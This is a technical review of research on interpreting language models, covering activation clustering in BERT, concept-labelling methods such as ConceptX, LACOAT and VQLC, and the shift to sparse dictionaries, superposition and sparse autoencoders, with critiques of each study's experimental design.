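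Few clusters matched part-of-speech tags or other grammatical categories in the lowest layers, and the most did in the middle and upper layers. The embedding layer provides a control that the annotation lacked. It contains the same words, so if spelling and typical word meaning were enough to produce clusters of nouns and verbs, those clusters should already appear there. Their increase in later layers suggests that BERT uses context to form them.

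Clusters matching a casing category also became more common in later layers, although capital letters are visible in the input. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of these clusters consisted of named entities, such as people and places, so the shared capitals were probably a side effect of grouping names. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers. This surprised Dalvi and colleagues, because the embedding layer explicitly includes each token's position.

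The results for meaning are harder to interpret. Matches with WordNet, which groups words by meaning, were most common in the embedding layer and declined after the middle layers, and matches with the LIWC word lists followed the same pattern. When Dalvi and colleagues read some of these early clusters, they found groups such as family relations and directions in space, which are clearly semantic. Yet in their summary they write that lower layers learn "shallow lexical concepts" while higher layers learn semantic relations, though elsewhere in the paper they say that the lower layers encode "lexical and meaning-related knowledge".

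Sajjad and colleagues attribute the decline to WordNet and LIWC giving a word the same categories in every sentence in this test. A higher layer that separates "land" the verb from "land" the noun departs from these fixed categories because it represents meaning more precisely. This explanation fits Coenen and colleagues' finding that BERT distinguishes word senses better in later layers. Semantic tags, which do depend on the sentence, had more matches in the upper layers.

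So the early layers seem to group words by their usual meaning, and the later ones by their meaning or role in a particular sentence. That account is reasonable, but it isn't quite what the paper's summary claims. To support the summary, annotators would also have to read clusters from a low layer and find fewer semantic labels there, because the 152 semantic labels in the last layer have no comparison.

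### Clusters with several labels

Dalvi and colleagues let annotators give a cluster as many labels as it needed, and many needed several. One cluster contains scores from American football games, so annotators labelled it as numbers, hyphenated words, game scores and American football. Another contains words such as "18-year-old", which are hyphenated, share an ending, describe age and serve as adjectives. Most clusters of people's names have three or more labels, for features such as having a capital letter, being a surname, and belonging to people of a particular origin or profession.

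As with the superlatives ending in "-est", the labels don't explain why the words are clustered together. One could test this by looking for tokens that have one of the properties without the others. If scores written as "21 to 14" were in the same cluster as "21-14", a score wouldn't need a hyphen to be in that cluster.

Other clusters, by contrast, have too few labels to tell them apart. Four of the annotated clusters have only the labels "suffix -ly" and "adverb", and three are labelled only as land animals. The annotators may have missed a distinction that BERT makes, or Ward's method may have split a single group because the researchers asked for 1,000 clusters. ACE's three kinds of ocean surface raised the same doubt.

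Words normally have several properties at once. A name in a news article has an origin, often a profession, and a position in the sentence. With 20 origins, five professions and two positions (first word or not), there are 200 possible combinations. Clustering would need a separate cluster for each, a fifth of the 1,000 available, and no cluster would represent "German" or "footballer" in general. A code that could add properties together would need only 27 atoms, one for each property, which is part of the reason researchers later turned to sparse dictionaries.

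Coenen and colleagues had already found signs that BERT's vectors encode word sense and grammar separately. They learned a projection of the vectors that brought out word senses and compared it with an earlier one that brought out grammatical structure. The two appeared to use nearly perpendicular parts of the space. If so, the squared distance between two tokens is roughly the sum of a semantic part, a grammatical part and a part for whatever else the vectors encode. Ward's method uses only the total, so it can group words that are moderately similar in several respects or very similar in one.

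Ward's tree recovers some of this structure. The two clusters of decimals are siblings, so their parent represents decimals in general, and clusters of American and British rock bands can merge into a single cluster of rock bands. But a tree can divide its items in only one order. If it first divides names by nationality and then by sport, German footballers will be grouped with other Germans, and no branch will contain all the footballers and nobody else.

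### The BERT ConceptNet dataset

Dalvi and colleagues used the annotated clusters to label much more text, so that other researchers could study BERT with categories taken from BERT itself. They first tried assigning each new token to the cluster with the nearest centroid. The results were inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters being "non-spherical and irregularly shaped".

Ward's method can also cause this problem by itself. At each step it makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their centroids, and unlike k-means, it never moves a point to a nearer centroid afterwards. Suppose ten activations lie at 0 on a line, one at 10, one at 23 and two at 36. After the identical points have merged, joining 10 with 23 would add 84.5 and joining 10 with the group at 0 would add 90.9, so 10 joins 23. This pair then joins the two points at 36, which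 adds 380, because joining the group at 0 would add 454. The two final clusters have centroids at 0 and 26.25. The point at 10 belongs to the second cluster, although it is 10 from the first centroid and 16.25 from the second.

Whatever the cause, the centroids of these clusters are a poor guide to which tokens belong to them, so the words nearest a centroid may not represent the whole cluster. This problem also makes the one-hot code less attractive.

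The researchers therefore trained a logistic regression classifier, which does not rely on the clusters' centres, to predict a token's cluster from its vector. Its precision was 75% on a held-out tenth of the data. To reduce the errors, they accepted a prediction only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.97. They do not report the precision of the accepted predictions.

They ran the classifier on two million more sentences from the same news collection to create the BERT ConceptNet dataset, which has 997,195 labelled tokens and 174 labels. If these sentences average about 20 tokens, as in the original sample, about one token in 40 received a label. The average label has 5,731 examples, but one cluster about social media grew to 42,108 tokens, while a cluster of fictional characters has 114, from only five different words. QCRI has since expanded the dataset to 1.7 million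 tokens and 219 labels.

As a demonstration, Dalvi and colleagues searched for the smallest set of BERT's units that a classifier could use to recognise a category. They needed 74 units for the general category "person" but only 19 for Muslim names, and concluded that BERT has units specialised for narrow concepts. However, the two tests used different data. The classifier for Muslim names only had to distinguish them from an equal number of randomly selected other words, which may be an easier task. BERT also may not rely on the same units that help a classifier recognise a name.

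### What remained untested

Dalvi and colleagues read and matched the clusters, but they didn't test whether BERT uses any of them. They never changed a vector to see whether BERT's predictions would change. ACE had at least measured how the class score responded to each concept.

The choice of layer widens this gap. During BERT's training, a token's last-layer vector is used only to predict the word in that token's own place, and no later layer can pass its information to other words. The annotated clusters could therefore affect BERT's prediction at one position, or the output of a classifier that uses the vectors, but not how BERT processes the rest of the sentence. Testing for such an effect would require vectors from an earlier layer. For example, one could insert a vector for "9.6" from the money cluster into a sentence about percentages and check whether BERT then expects "billion"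 instead of "percent" as the next word.

Researchers also choose the number of clusters. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with other values of K and other samples of news, and found a consistent overall pattern of matches, though individual clusters must change with K. For a later dataset covering five models, QCRI used 600 clusters per layer. The annotators approved three-quarters of the merged pairs, which suggests that BERT's vectors have sensible groupings at more than one level. Neither the 1,000 clusters nor the 174 labels should be treated as an estimate of how many concepts BERT has.

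All of these clusters came from news articles, which could explain why sport and places are so common in the labels. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes single units in BERT that responded to one clear pattern in the sentences of one dataset, but to a different pattern in another. The paper attributes this partly to common corpora each covering only a small part of the range of possible sentences, and recommends using several. Its evidence concerns units, not clusters, but the same thing could happen to a cluster. A group that contains only seafood in the news might include a wide range of sea creatures in biology textbooks. Sajjad and colleagues' other samples can't rule this out because they came from the same news collection.

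Clustering also assigns every token to a group and doesn't describe the regions between tokens. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) explored the space more directly by moving through it step by step. It found regions that matched distinct word senses, but also "voids" that matched no sense a person could identify. If a cluster has an irregular shape, its centroid could fall into such a void even when every word in the cluster is easy to understand. Researchers who want to intervene on BERT by inserting a centroid would need to check for this first.

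## Labelling, scaling and using language-model clusters, 2022–2026

The BERT study relied on people to interpret its clusters, did not establish whether BERT uses them, and could handle only about 200,000 tokens at a time. Over the next four years, researchers at QCRI and at Dalhousie University in Canada, many of them from the original team, worked on all three problems.

### Labelling clusters without annotators

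Three annotators had read 279 clusters from one layer of one model. With 1,000 clusters per layer, seven 12-layer models have 84,000 clusters in total, far too many to read. Sajjad and colleagues therefore used the 90% rule from the BERT study to match clusters to existing categories, and called the framework ConceptX.

The formula in their paper divides the overlap by the number of words in the category, so a cluster would need to contain 90% of all the nouns to count as a noun cluster. This must be a mistake, since hardly any of 1,000 clusters could pass this test. Later papers from the group divide by the size of the cluster.

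The uncased version of BERT, which reads text with the capitals removed, had slightly more matching clusters than the cased version (50.4% against 47.2%). Sajjad and colleagues speculate that removing capitals makes the training task harder, and that harder tasks make a model learn more about language. A three-point gap between two models is weak evidence for this, and they say that finding the cause would take more controlled experiments. ALBERT's clusters changed less from layer to layer than those of the other models, which is easier to explain because ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer.

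*ConceptX* (2022), a paper on an annotation platform of the same name, combines the rule with human judgement. The platform first labels the clusters that the rule can match, so annotators don't have to label groups such as plural nouns by hand. Annotators then look at clusters with example sentences and judge whether neighbouring clusters, such as one of Hindu names and one of Muslim names, would make sense together.

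People must still name any cluster that matches no existing list. *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) instead used large language models to annotate clusters. A language model can label any group of words, and its labels can be finer than part-of-speech tags. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) cites the study as finding that adverbs can be subdivided into adverbs of time, manner, place and so on.

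### How fine-tuning changes the clusters

People usually *fine-tune* BERT before using it, training it further on labelled examples of one task. If a model uses its clusters, fine-tuning should change them to suit the new task.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, tested this with BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, to detect hate speech, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the same sentences through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, grouped each layer's representations into 600 clusters, and counted the clusters in one version that had a 95% match in the other.

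For sentiment, many clusters matched in the lower layers and almost none in the last layers. But even in the embedding layer, the overlap was only 52% for BERT, 46% for XLM-R and 38% for ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues conclude that every layer changes substantially. That conclusion is less certain for the early layers, because Ward's method may form different clusters from slightly different vectors, and the 95% match requirement is strict. They could have checked by adding a little noise to the original vectors, clustering them again, and counting how many clusters still matched.

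The changes in the upper layers are clearer, because they depend on the task. After the researchers trained BERT to classify sentiment, fewer than 5% of the clusters in its last layers matched a part of speech. When they trained it to tag parts of speech instead, about 84% did, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model. The loss of grammatical clusters was greatest in ALBERT, where the share matching a detailed grammatical role, averaged over layers, fell from 25.6% to 4.1% after training on sentiment.

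The sentiment models also developed clusters for positive and negative sentences. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its tokens came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters the same way. The original models had only neutral clusters by this rule, but many clusters in the last layers of the fine-tuned models were positive or negative. The words in a positive cluster need not be positive themselves, since the model may shift the vectors of all the words in a favourable review in the same direction. The clustered sentences came from the training data, so some of the separation may be due to answers the model had memorised.

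Durrani and colleagues report using these clusters to generate adversarial triggers, words that change a model's prediction when added to the input. As with the phrases that Yeh and colleagues added to film reviews, this shows that the model responds to the words but does not show that clustering was needed to find them.

### Explaining a single prediction

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used clusters to explain individual predictions rather than to describe a model in general. Most explanations of a prediction highlight the words that influenced it, but a highlighted word can be ambiguous. "Trump" may be a verb, a surname or part of a building's name. The cluster that contains the word's vector can show which of these meanings the model represented.

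Their method, latent concept attribution (LACOAT), has four steps:

1. Cluster the vectors of the training data with Ward's method, into 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task. These include the vector of the classification token, a marker that BERT adds to each text and from which the fine-tuned model reads its answer.
2. For a new text, find the tokens that influenced the prediction most. LACOAT uses integrated gradients, which multiplies a token's vector by the average gradient of the class score along a straight line from zero to that vector. It keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total.
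3. Assign each of these tokens to a cluster with a logistic regression classifier.
4. Give ChatGPT the text and the cluster's words or sentences, and ask what they have in common.

In one example, BERT misclassified a negative film review as positive. The review's classification token fell into a cluster of mixed reviews, with phrases such as "manages to charm" beside "never quite lives up to its promise". A reader could take this mix as a warning that the prediction was unreliable. When Yu and colleagues replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the review, BERT classified it correctly, and its token fell into a cluster that contained only negative opinions.

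Four annotators judged explanations for 50 predictions, of which 28 were correct. They found the cluster relevant to the prediction in 48 cases and helpful for understanding it in 44. ChatGPT's text helped in only 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in four. Sixteen of the 17 helpful texts concerned correct predictions, although people most need an explanation when the model is wrong. For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly replied that it found no relationship.

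Agreement on the five questions ranged from a kappa of 0.35 (whether the cluster was relevant) to 0.80 (one of the questions about ChatGPT's text). These figures are probably too high because, as in the BERT study, they measure each annotator's agreement with a consensus that the annotator helped to form. When Yu and colleagues included the model's prediction in the prompt, ChatGPT wrote an explanation that fitted the prediction even when the prediction was wrong, so they left it out.

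In a second study, annotators scored LACOAT against two other kinds of explanation, including plain word highlighting. LACOAT's average score was at least as good as those of both alternatives for 89% of the examples. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't measure how often annotators preferred LACOAT.

Step 3 is a weak point. In BERT's last layer, the classifier picked the correct cluster for 84% of held-out tokens in the part-of-speech model but only 68% in the sentiment model. For sentiment, the correct cluster was among its top five choices 94% of the time, which suggests that the clusters lie very close together. A reader may therefore see examples from a neighbouring cluster, which could have the right sentiment but the wrong subject.

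### Removing a cluster from the prediction

Yu and colleagues also intervened on the model, which the BERT study had not done. They averaged the vectors in the most important cluster, subtracted this average from the text's last-layer classification vector, and reran the prediction. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The table shows the results for RoBERTa.

| Task | Original accuracy | After subtracting the cluster | After subtracting random vectors |
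|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The first two drops are large, but the test may remove much more than one concept. A cluster's average lies close to its members, so subtracting it from a member leaves a vector near zero. The model would then give nearly the same answer to every text and be right about half the time on a task with two balanced classes, which is roughly what happened. A random vector in 768 dimensions is a weak control because it is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters.

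A stricter control would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label. The researchers found that about 95% of the clusters in RoBERTa's last layer contained only positive or only negative texts. If subtracting the average of any positive cluster would have changed the prediction just as often, the model depends on "positive", and the experiment gives no evidence about a narrower concept such as "praise for the actors". Accuracy fell much less in the third task, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the relevant information being spread over several clusters.

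### The cost of Ward's method

LACOAT still used Ward's method, which stored a distance for every pair of tokens, so it had the same limit on data as the BERT study. A set of 200,000 tokens has about 20 billion pairs. At eight bytes each, the distances take up 160 gigabytes, and software that stores each distance twice or makes working copies needs more, hence the team's estimate of 400 gigabytes. The vectors would fit into less than one gigabyte. The memory needed for the distances grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a million tokens would need 25 times as much, or about 10,000 gigabytes.

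Hawasly and colleagues looked for a less computationally demanding algorithm. They tried K-means, which stores only the vectors, the centroids and some distances between them, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of tokens. They also tried the leaders algorithm, which passes over the data once and groups each token with an earlier one if the two are close enough. It replaces each group with its average, and Ward's method then clusters the averages.

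Since nobody knows the correct clusters in BERT, the researchers fine-tuned it on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where the last layers should group words by tag. They then measured *alignment*, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag. They also measured *coverage*, the share of tags with at least one such cluster, because 600 clusters containing only nouns would still have perfect alignment.

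The table shows results for the last layer of the part-of-speech model. Memory and processor time are averages over the last three layers, and Hawasly and colleagues report them only for the largest dataset each algorithm could handle.

| Algorithm | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's method | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| k-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | – | – |
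| Leaders, then Ward's | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| k-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB | 9.0 hours |

K-means did better than Ward's method even on the same data. This is a bit surprising, because Dalvi and colleagues had described BERT's clusters as irregularly shaped, and k-means draws simple boundaries halfway between centroids. Ward's method may have done worse because it never moves a token to a better cluster after a merge. It also produced more small clusters and a few very large ones. Using more data raised coverage by another 15 points, so rarer tags seem to need more examples to get their own cluster.

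However, the test favours k-means, because fine-tuning pushes the vectors of each tag together, which should make the groups more compact than those in the original BERT. The test also can't be used to check whether k-means would find the cluster of decimals that come from percentages, since all decimals have the same tag. In their paper on LACOAT, Yu and colleagues warn that k-means may miss clusters with irregular boundaries.

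The savings allowed Hawasly and colleagues to cluster phrases of two to five words and apply the method to Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. In its 20th layer, 27.5% of clusters matched a part of speech, and 56% of part-of-speech tags had a matching cluster. When they halved the data by removing words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times, the share of tags with a matching cluster fell to 29%. They take this as evidence that clustering needs a lot of data. But some parts of speech, such as determiners ("the", "this"), consist almost entirely of very common words, so the filter removed those tags too. Deleting half of the tokens at random would have separated the effect of having less data from the effect of losing those tags.

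### Learning the clusters with a codebook

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, replaced the clustering algorithm with a small neural network. Their method, VQLC, trains on activations from a language model that stays fixed. It has three parts:

- An *encoder* turns an activation h into a vector z of the same length. It applies a linear map and adds a small non-linear correction.
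- A *codebook* contains 400 vectors. The method replaces z with the nearest one, e.
- A *decoder* tries to rebuild h from e alone. Its output is ĥ.

Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + 0.25 |z − e|².

The first term favours codebook vectors that preserve the information in the activations. The second pulls the encoder's outputs towards the codebook, treating e as a constant. Choosing the nearest vector is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method passes the gradient from the decoder straight to the encoder, as if the replacement had not happened.

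VQLC updates the codebook without gradients. For each vector e, it keeps a running count of the outputs assigned to e and a running sum of those outputs, with older batches gradually losing weight. It then sets e to the sum divided by the count. This is an incremental k-means update. VQLC's code is still one-hot, and without the encoder and decoder the method would amount to k-means on small batches of data.

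Yu and colleagues compared the memory use and running time of VQLC, k-means and LACOAT on film-review activations from the language model Qwen2.5. At 500,000 tokens, VQLC needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory and k-means needed 17.5. LACOAT needed 229 gigabytes at 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two are for graphics-card memory and LACOAT's is for ordinary memory. VQLC took about nine minutes and k-means about seven, while LACOAT took three and a half hours for 100,000 tokens.

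The advantage over Ward's method is real, but the advantage over k-means probably comes from processing the data in batches. Some versions of k-means also do this, but Yu and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

To compare the quality of the concepts, they removed each text's assigned concept from the vector the model uses for its answer and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. They did this by orthogonal projection, which subtracts everything that points along the concept vector v:

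h − (h · v / |v|²) v.

They tested four language models on news topics, toxic comments and film reviews. In the main results, for three of the models, VQLC caused the largest change in six of nine cases. With BERT, reported separately, it did so in one of three. Some of the margins were tiny. For toxic comments with Qwen2.5, VQLC scored 0.168 and LACOAT 0.167, but VQLC's score varied by about 0.016 between runs.

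The measure has the same problem as LACOAT's subtraction. In the rectangle example, the right-hand cluster has the centroid (10,1). Removing that direction from the activation (10,2) leaves about (−0.1, 1), which is less than 1% of its squared length, so the edit removes almost everything and not only what is specific to the cluster. The results for BERT and RoBERTa suggest that something similar happened in those models. If a confident model loses all its information and must guess, its confidence should fall by about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. For all three methods, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.47 to 0.50 on the two-class tasks and by 0.72 to 0.73 on news, which has four classes. Because these falls are all so close to the ceiling, the differences between them are weak evidence about which method found better concepts.

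The results for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 are more informative because they are further from the ceiling, and VQLC was ahead in five of those six cases. Its largest lead was for toxic comments with Llama-2, at 0.123 compared with 0.080 for LACOAT and 0.050 for k-means. However, the concept vectors are averages of the encoder's outputs, while the vector being edited comes directly from the language model. The test therefore makes sense only if the encoder stays close to the model's own space, as Yu and colleagues designed it to.

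They also asked three language models to rank the explanations for 50 texts in each of the 12 cases. VQLC had the best average rank in eight cases, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. They told the judges to prefer concepts that matched the text's specific topic, so the rankings are evidence that VQLC's clusters are specific, but not that the model being explained uses them.

### Codebooks across layers

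Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, had earlier trained a codebook to link two layers. A transformer's layers mostly add to a running vector, so the same information recurs across layers. Their network takes activations from a lower layer (the eighth in BERT), replaces each with a codebook vector, and predicts the activations of a higher layer (the twelfth). This is meant to make the codebook keep the information that matters for later computation. But the decoder also receives the encoder's outputs from before the replacement, so the network can predict well even if the codebook doesn't hold all of that information.

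In one test, Garg and colleagues removed the direction of a text's most important concept and measured a classifier's accuracy on the edited vectors. For film reviews with RoBERTa, accuracy fell to 6%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the edit must have reversed most of the answers. A version that used only one layer had nearly the same effect, so the link between layers can't explain the drop. With BERT, sparse autoencoders had a larger effect than the codebook on two of the three tasks.

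*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) extends the search for latent concepts to models of program code.

### Turning a sparse autoencoder into a clustering

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two newer language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. An SAE describes a token by several features with different weights, so they had to decide what would count as the token's "concept". In the main comparison, they assigned each token to its strongest feature, averaged the activations of all tokens that shared a strongest feature, and removed the direction of that average. For news topics with Qwen3.5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.338, compared with 0.444 for VQLC.

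This procedure turns the SAE into a clustering by recording only which feature is strongest for each input. If a headline about a football club's finances activates a football feature and, slightly less strongly, a business feature, the comparison treats the headline as football only.

Yu and colleagues also tried treating each set of five strongest features as one concept. For news topics with Qwen3.5, this produced 176,251 concepts, of which fewer than one in ten occurred in the test texts. Clustering is a poor fit for words with several properties for the same reason, because the number of clusters multiplies when every combination gets its own.

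A third version used the SAE more as intended, setting a token's five strongest features to zero and rebuilding the activation from the rest. The table shows the change in confidence for each version.

| Model and task | VQLC | Strongest feature as a cluster | Set of five features as a cluster | Five features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.167 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3.5, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.327 |
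| Qwen3.5, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 3, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.013 |

VQLC had a larger effect than setting only the strongest SAE feature to zero in all six cases, but setting five features to zero had a larger effect than VQLC in two of them. For toxic comments with Qwen3.5, VQLC still changed the predicted label more often (57% of texts against 28%), so the ranking depends on the measure. Some of the SAE's effect may also come from errors in reconstructing the activation, which would alter the output even if no feature were set to zero.

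Two other differences favour VQLC. It learned its 400 concepts from the task's training texts, whereas the SAEs were ready-made. Also, projecting out an average activation can remove most of the activation vector, while setting a few features to zero may remove only a small part. A fairer comparison would use the whole sparse code and match the edits by how much of the activation they remove.

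## Why researchers turned to sparse dictionaries, 2021–2024

The case for sparse dictionaries rests on the claim that a network's activations are sums of *features*. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The term is about as hard to define as "concept". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards defining a feature as any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote its own unit. This definition allows for features that no person understands.

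### Colour, language and grammatical role

Suppose a language model reads colour words in ten languages, and each word has one of ten grammatical roles. Suppose also that the activation for a word is

x = 3 · colour + 2 · language + 1 · grammatical role.

Each colour, language and role has its own direction, and the 30 directions are perpendicular and have length one. All values are equally likely, and the three properties are independent. The activation for "rojo" as the subject of a sentence is three steps along "red", two along "Spanish" and one along "subject".

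A property with ten equally likely values adds 0.9 times its squared weight to the total variance. Colour contributes 8.1, language 3.6 and grammatical role 0.9, for a total of 12.6. The table shows how much of that total each description explains.

| Description | Vectors needed | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per colour | 10 | 64% |
| One cluster per pair of colour and language | 100 | 93% |
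| One cluster per combination of all three | 1,000 | 100% |
| Dictionary with three active atoms per activation | 30 | 100% |

A hundred clusters explain 92.9% of the variance without revealing that the model represents grammatical role, because each cluster contains all ten roles in equal shares. Adding clusters helps very little at first. With 200, each original cluster can be split into two groups of roles, but the explained variance rises only to 93.7%.

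The dictionary shortens the list that a researcher has to read, but not the description of a single activation, because picking one of 1,000 clusters takes about ten bits, and so does picking one colour, one language and one role. The dictionary also needs less varied data, since it can describe a combination that never occurred in training, while k-means needs examples of all 1,000.

These advantages depend on the properties varying independently. If each language used only one colour word, and no two languages used the same one, only 100 combinations would occur and 100 clusters would cover them all. The argument also applies only to one-hot codes, which give each activation one label, and k-means can produce other kinds of code. One could cluster the activations by colour, subtract each centroid from its members, cluster the remainders by language, and then do the same for grammatical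 role. Three rounds of ten clusters would produce 30 centroids, and every activation could be rebuilt by adding three of them, but it would then have three labels.

The BERT clusters with several labels had already suggested that real activations combine properties in this way. The example shows why such combinations would be a problem for clustering, but not how often they occur in a real network.

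### Sparse coding of BERT

Researchers first learned sparse dictionaries for older word vectors, which do not depend on context. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "apple", which such a dictionary splits into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile & IT" and 0.42 "other". Clustering would have to put "apple" with either the fruits or the phone makers.

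Yun and colleagues proposed that BERT's vectors, which do depend on context, are also sparse sums. They learned one dictionary for the vectors from all 12 layers. One of them, Bruno Olshausen, had studied sparse coding in the brain's visual system in the 1990s. For a fixed dictionary, their method finds the code that minimises

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the weights),

with no weight below zero. The second term makes it costly to use many atoms. The method alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary, as NMF does, and takes in 200 vectors at a time. Yun and colleagues gave frequent words less influence on the dictionary, so they didn't have to remove words like "the", as Dalvi and colleagues did for their clusters.

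One atom came to represent "left" as a verb. In the embedding layer, its strongest examples included "left" in several senses, but by the fourth layer they were all verbs. A classifier using only this atom's weight told the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. The atom's classifier had an easier task, since it handled only one word and the tagger has to handle all of them. Clustering might also have found this distinction, since Coenen and colleagues had seen the senses of "die" form separate groups.

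Other atoms responded to patterns that span several words. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in the sixth layer fit this pattern, but 64.5% did in the eighth layer and 95.5% in the tenth.

Because an atom's weight can take any value, Yun and colleagues could also edit a sentence and measure how much the weight changed, whereas a cluster label would have shown only whether the word stayed in its cluster. They tried this with an atom for runs of adjectives, using a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The weight was 9.5 for the original sentence, 9.2 with other favourable adjectives, 8.2 with unfavourable ones, and 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic". So the atom may respond to strong opinions as well as to runs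 of adjectives.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition became the main argument for sparse dictionaries a year after Yun and colleagues' method, which was not based on it. Elhage and colleagues were trying to explain why single units respond to several unrelated things. They hypothesized that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it represents them as overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

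To find out whether a network would learn to do this, they trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. To make some features more important than others, the training penalised errors on them more heavily.

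The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store their difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is zero, this recovers both correctly. If both are 0.8, then h is zero and the network loses both. But if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, both are active for only one input in 10,000.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also adds a false signal of 0.31 to each neighbour. A negative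 bias b can remove these small false signals. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

The argument about having more features than dimensions is separate from the one about sums. Having more features than dimensions is a problem for PCA, which can't find more directions than there are dimensions, and for reading units one at a time. It needn't be a problem for k-means, which can have as many clusters as there are data points. Dalvi and colleagues found 1,000 clusters in a space of 768 dimensions. If only one of the five pentagon features were ever active at a time, the activations would lie along five lines from the origin, and k-means could separate them quite well. It would separate them less well if several were active together.

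Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction with an example from neuroscience, in which a population of neurons represents four shapes in four colours. It could have 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". It could also have eight, one per shape and one per colour. Or it could represent all 16 combinations with on-off patterns over four neurons. K-means can match the 16-neuron scheme, but the eight-neuron scheme needs a code with two active entries, even though it has no superposition.

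Superposition would still affect clustering, because two activations with nothing in common may look alike if their features have partly similar directions. Elhage and colleagues give this warning about comparing activations by the angle between them, but it applies to any clustering based on closeness.

"Toy Models of Superposition" lists three ways to deal with superposition: train networks without it, find the overlapping directions after training with sparse coding, or combine the two. It predicts that the second would be a major engineering problem, because a large model might require factorising a matrix with millions of columns and billions of rows.

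### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation. It learns a layer that computes the code in one step. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use this design:

- The *encoder* computes the code, c = ReLU(Mx + b). Each row of M is an atom of length one, and b is a list of learned thresholds.
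- The *decoder* rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Mᵀc, which is the sum of the atoms weighted by the code.
- Training minimises |x − x̂|² + α|c|₁, where |c|₁ is the sum of the weights in the code.

In the colour-word example, the rows of the ideal M are the 30 feature directions. Multiplying M by the activation for "rojo" gives 3 for "red", 2 for "Spanish", 1 for "subject" and 0 for everything else. The decoder then adds the three parts back together to reconstruct the activation.

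The penalty distorts the code slightly. Lowering an active weight by δ adds δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by αδ, so their sum is smallest when each weight is lowered by α/2. With α = 0.2, the code is 2.9, 1.9 and 0.9. With α = 2, it is 2, 1 and 0, so it no longer includes grammatical role. A sparse autoencoder can therefore also miss a weak feature, though for a different reason than k-means does.

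Choosing α is a bit like choosing the number of clusters. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the curve of reconstruction error against sparsity and found none, which they take as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

### The first results, 2023

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two small language models from the Pythia family, whose activations are vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers. To measure how interpretable an atom was, they gave GPT-4 five text fragments on which the atom was highly active and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activity on other fragments, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

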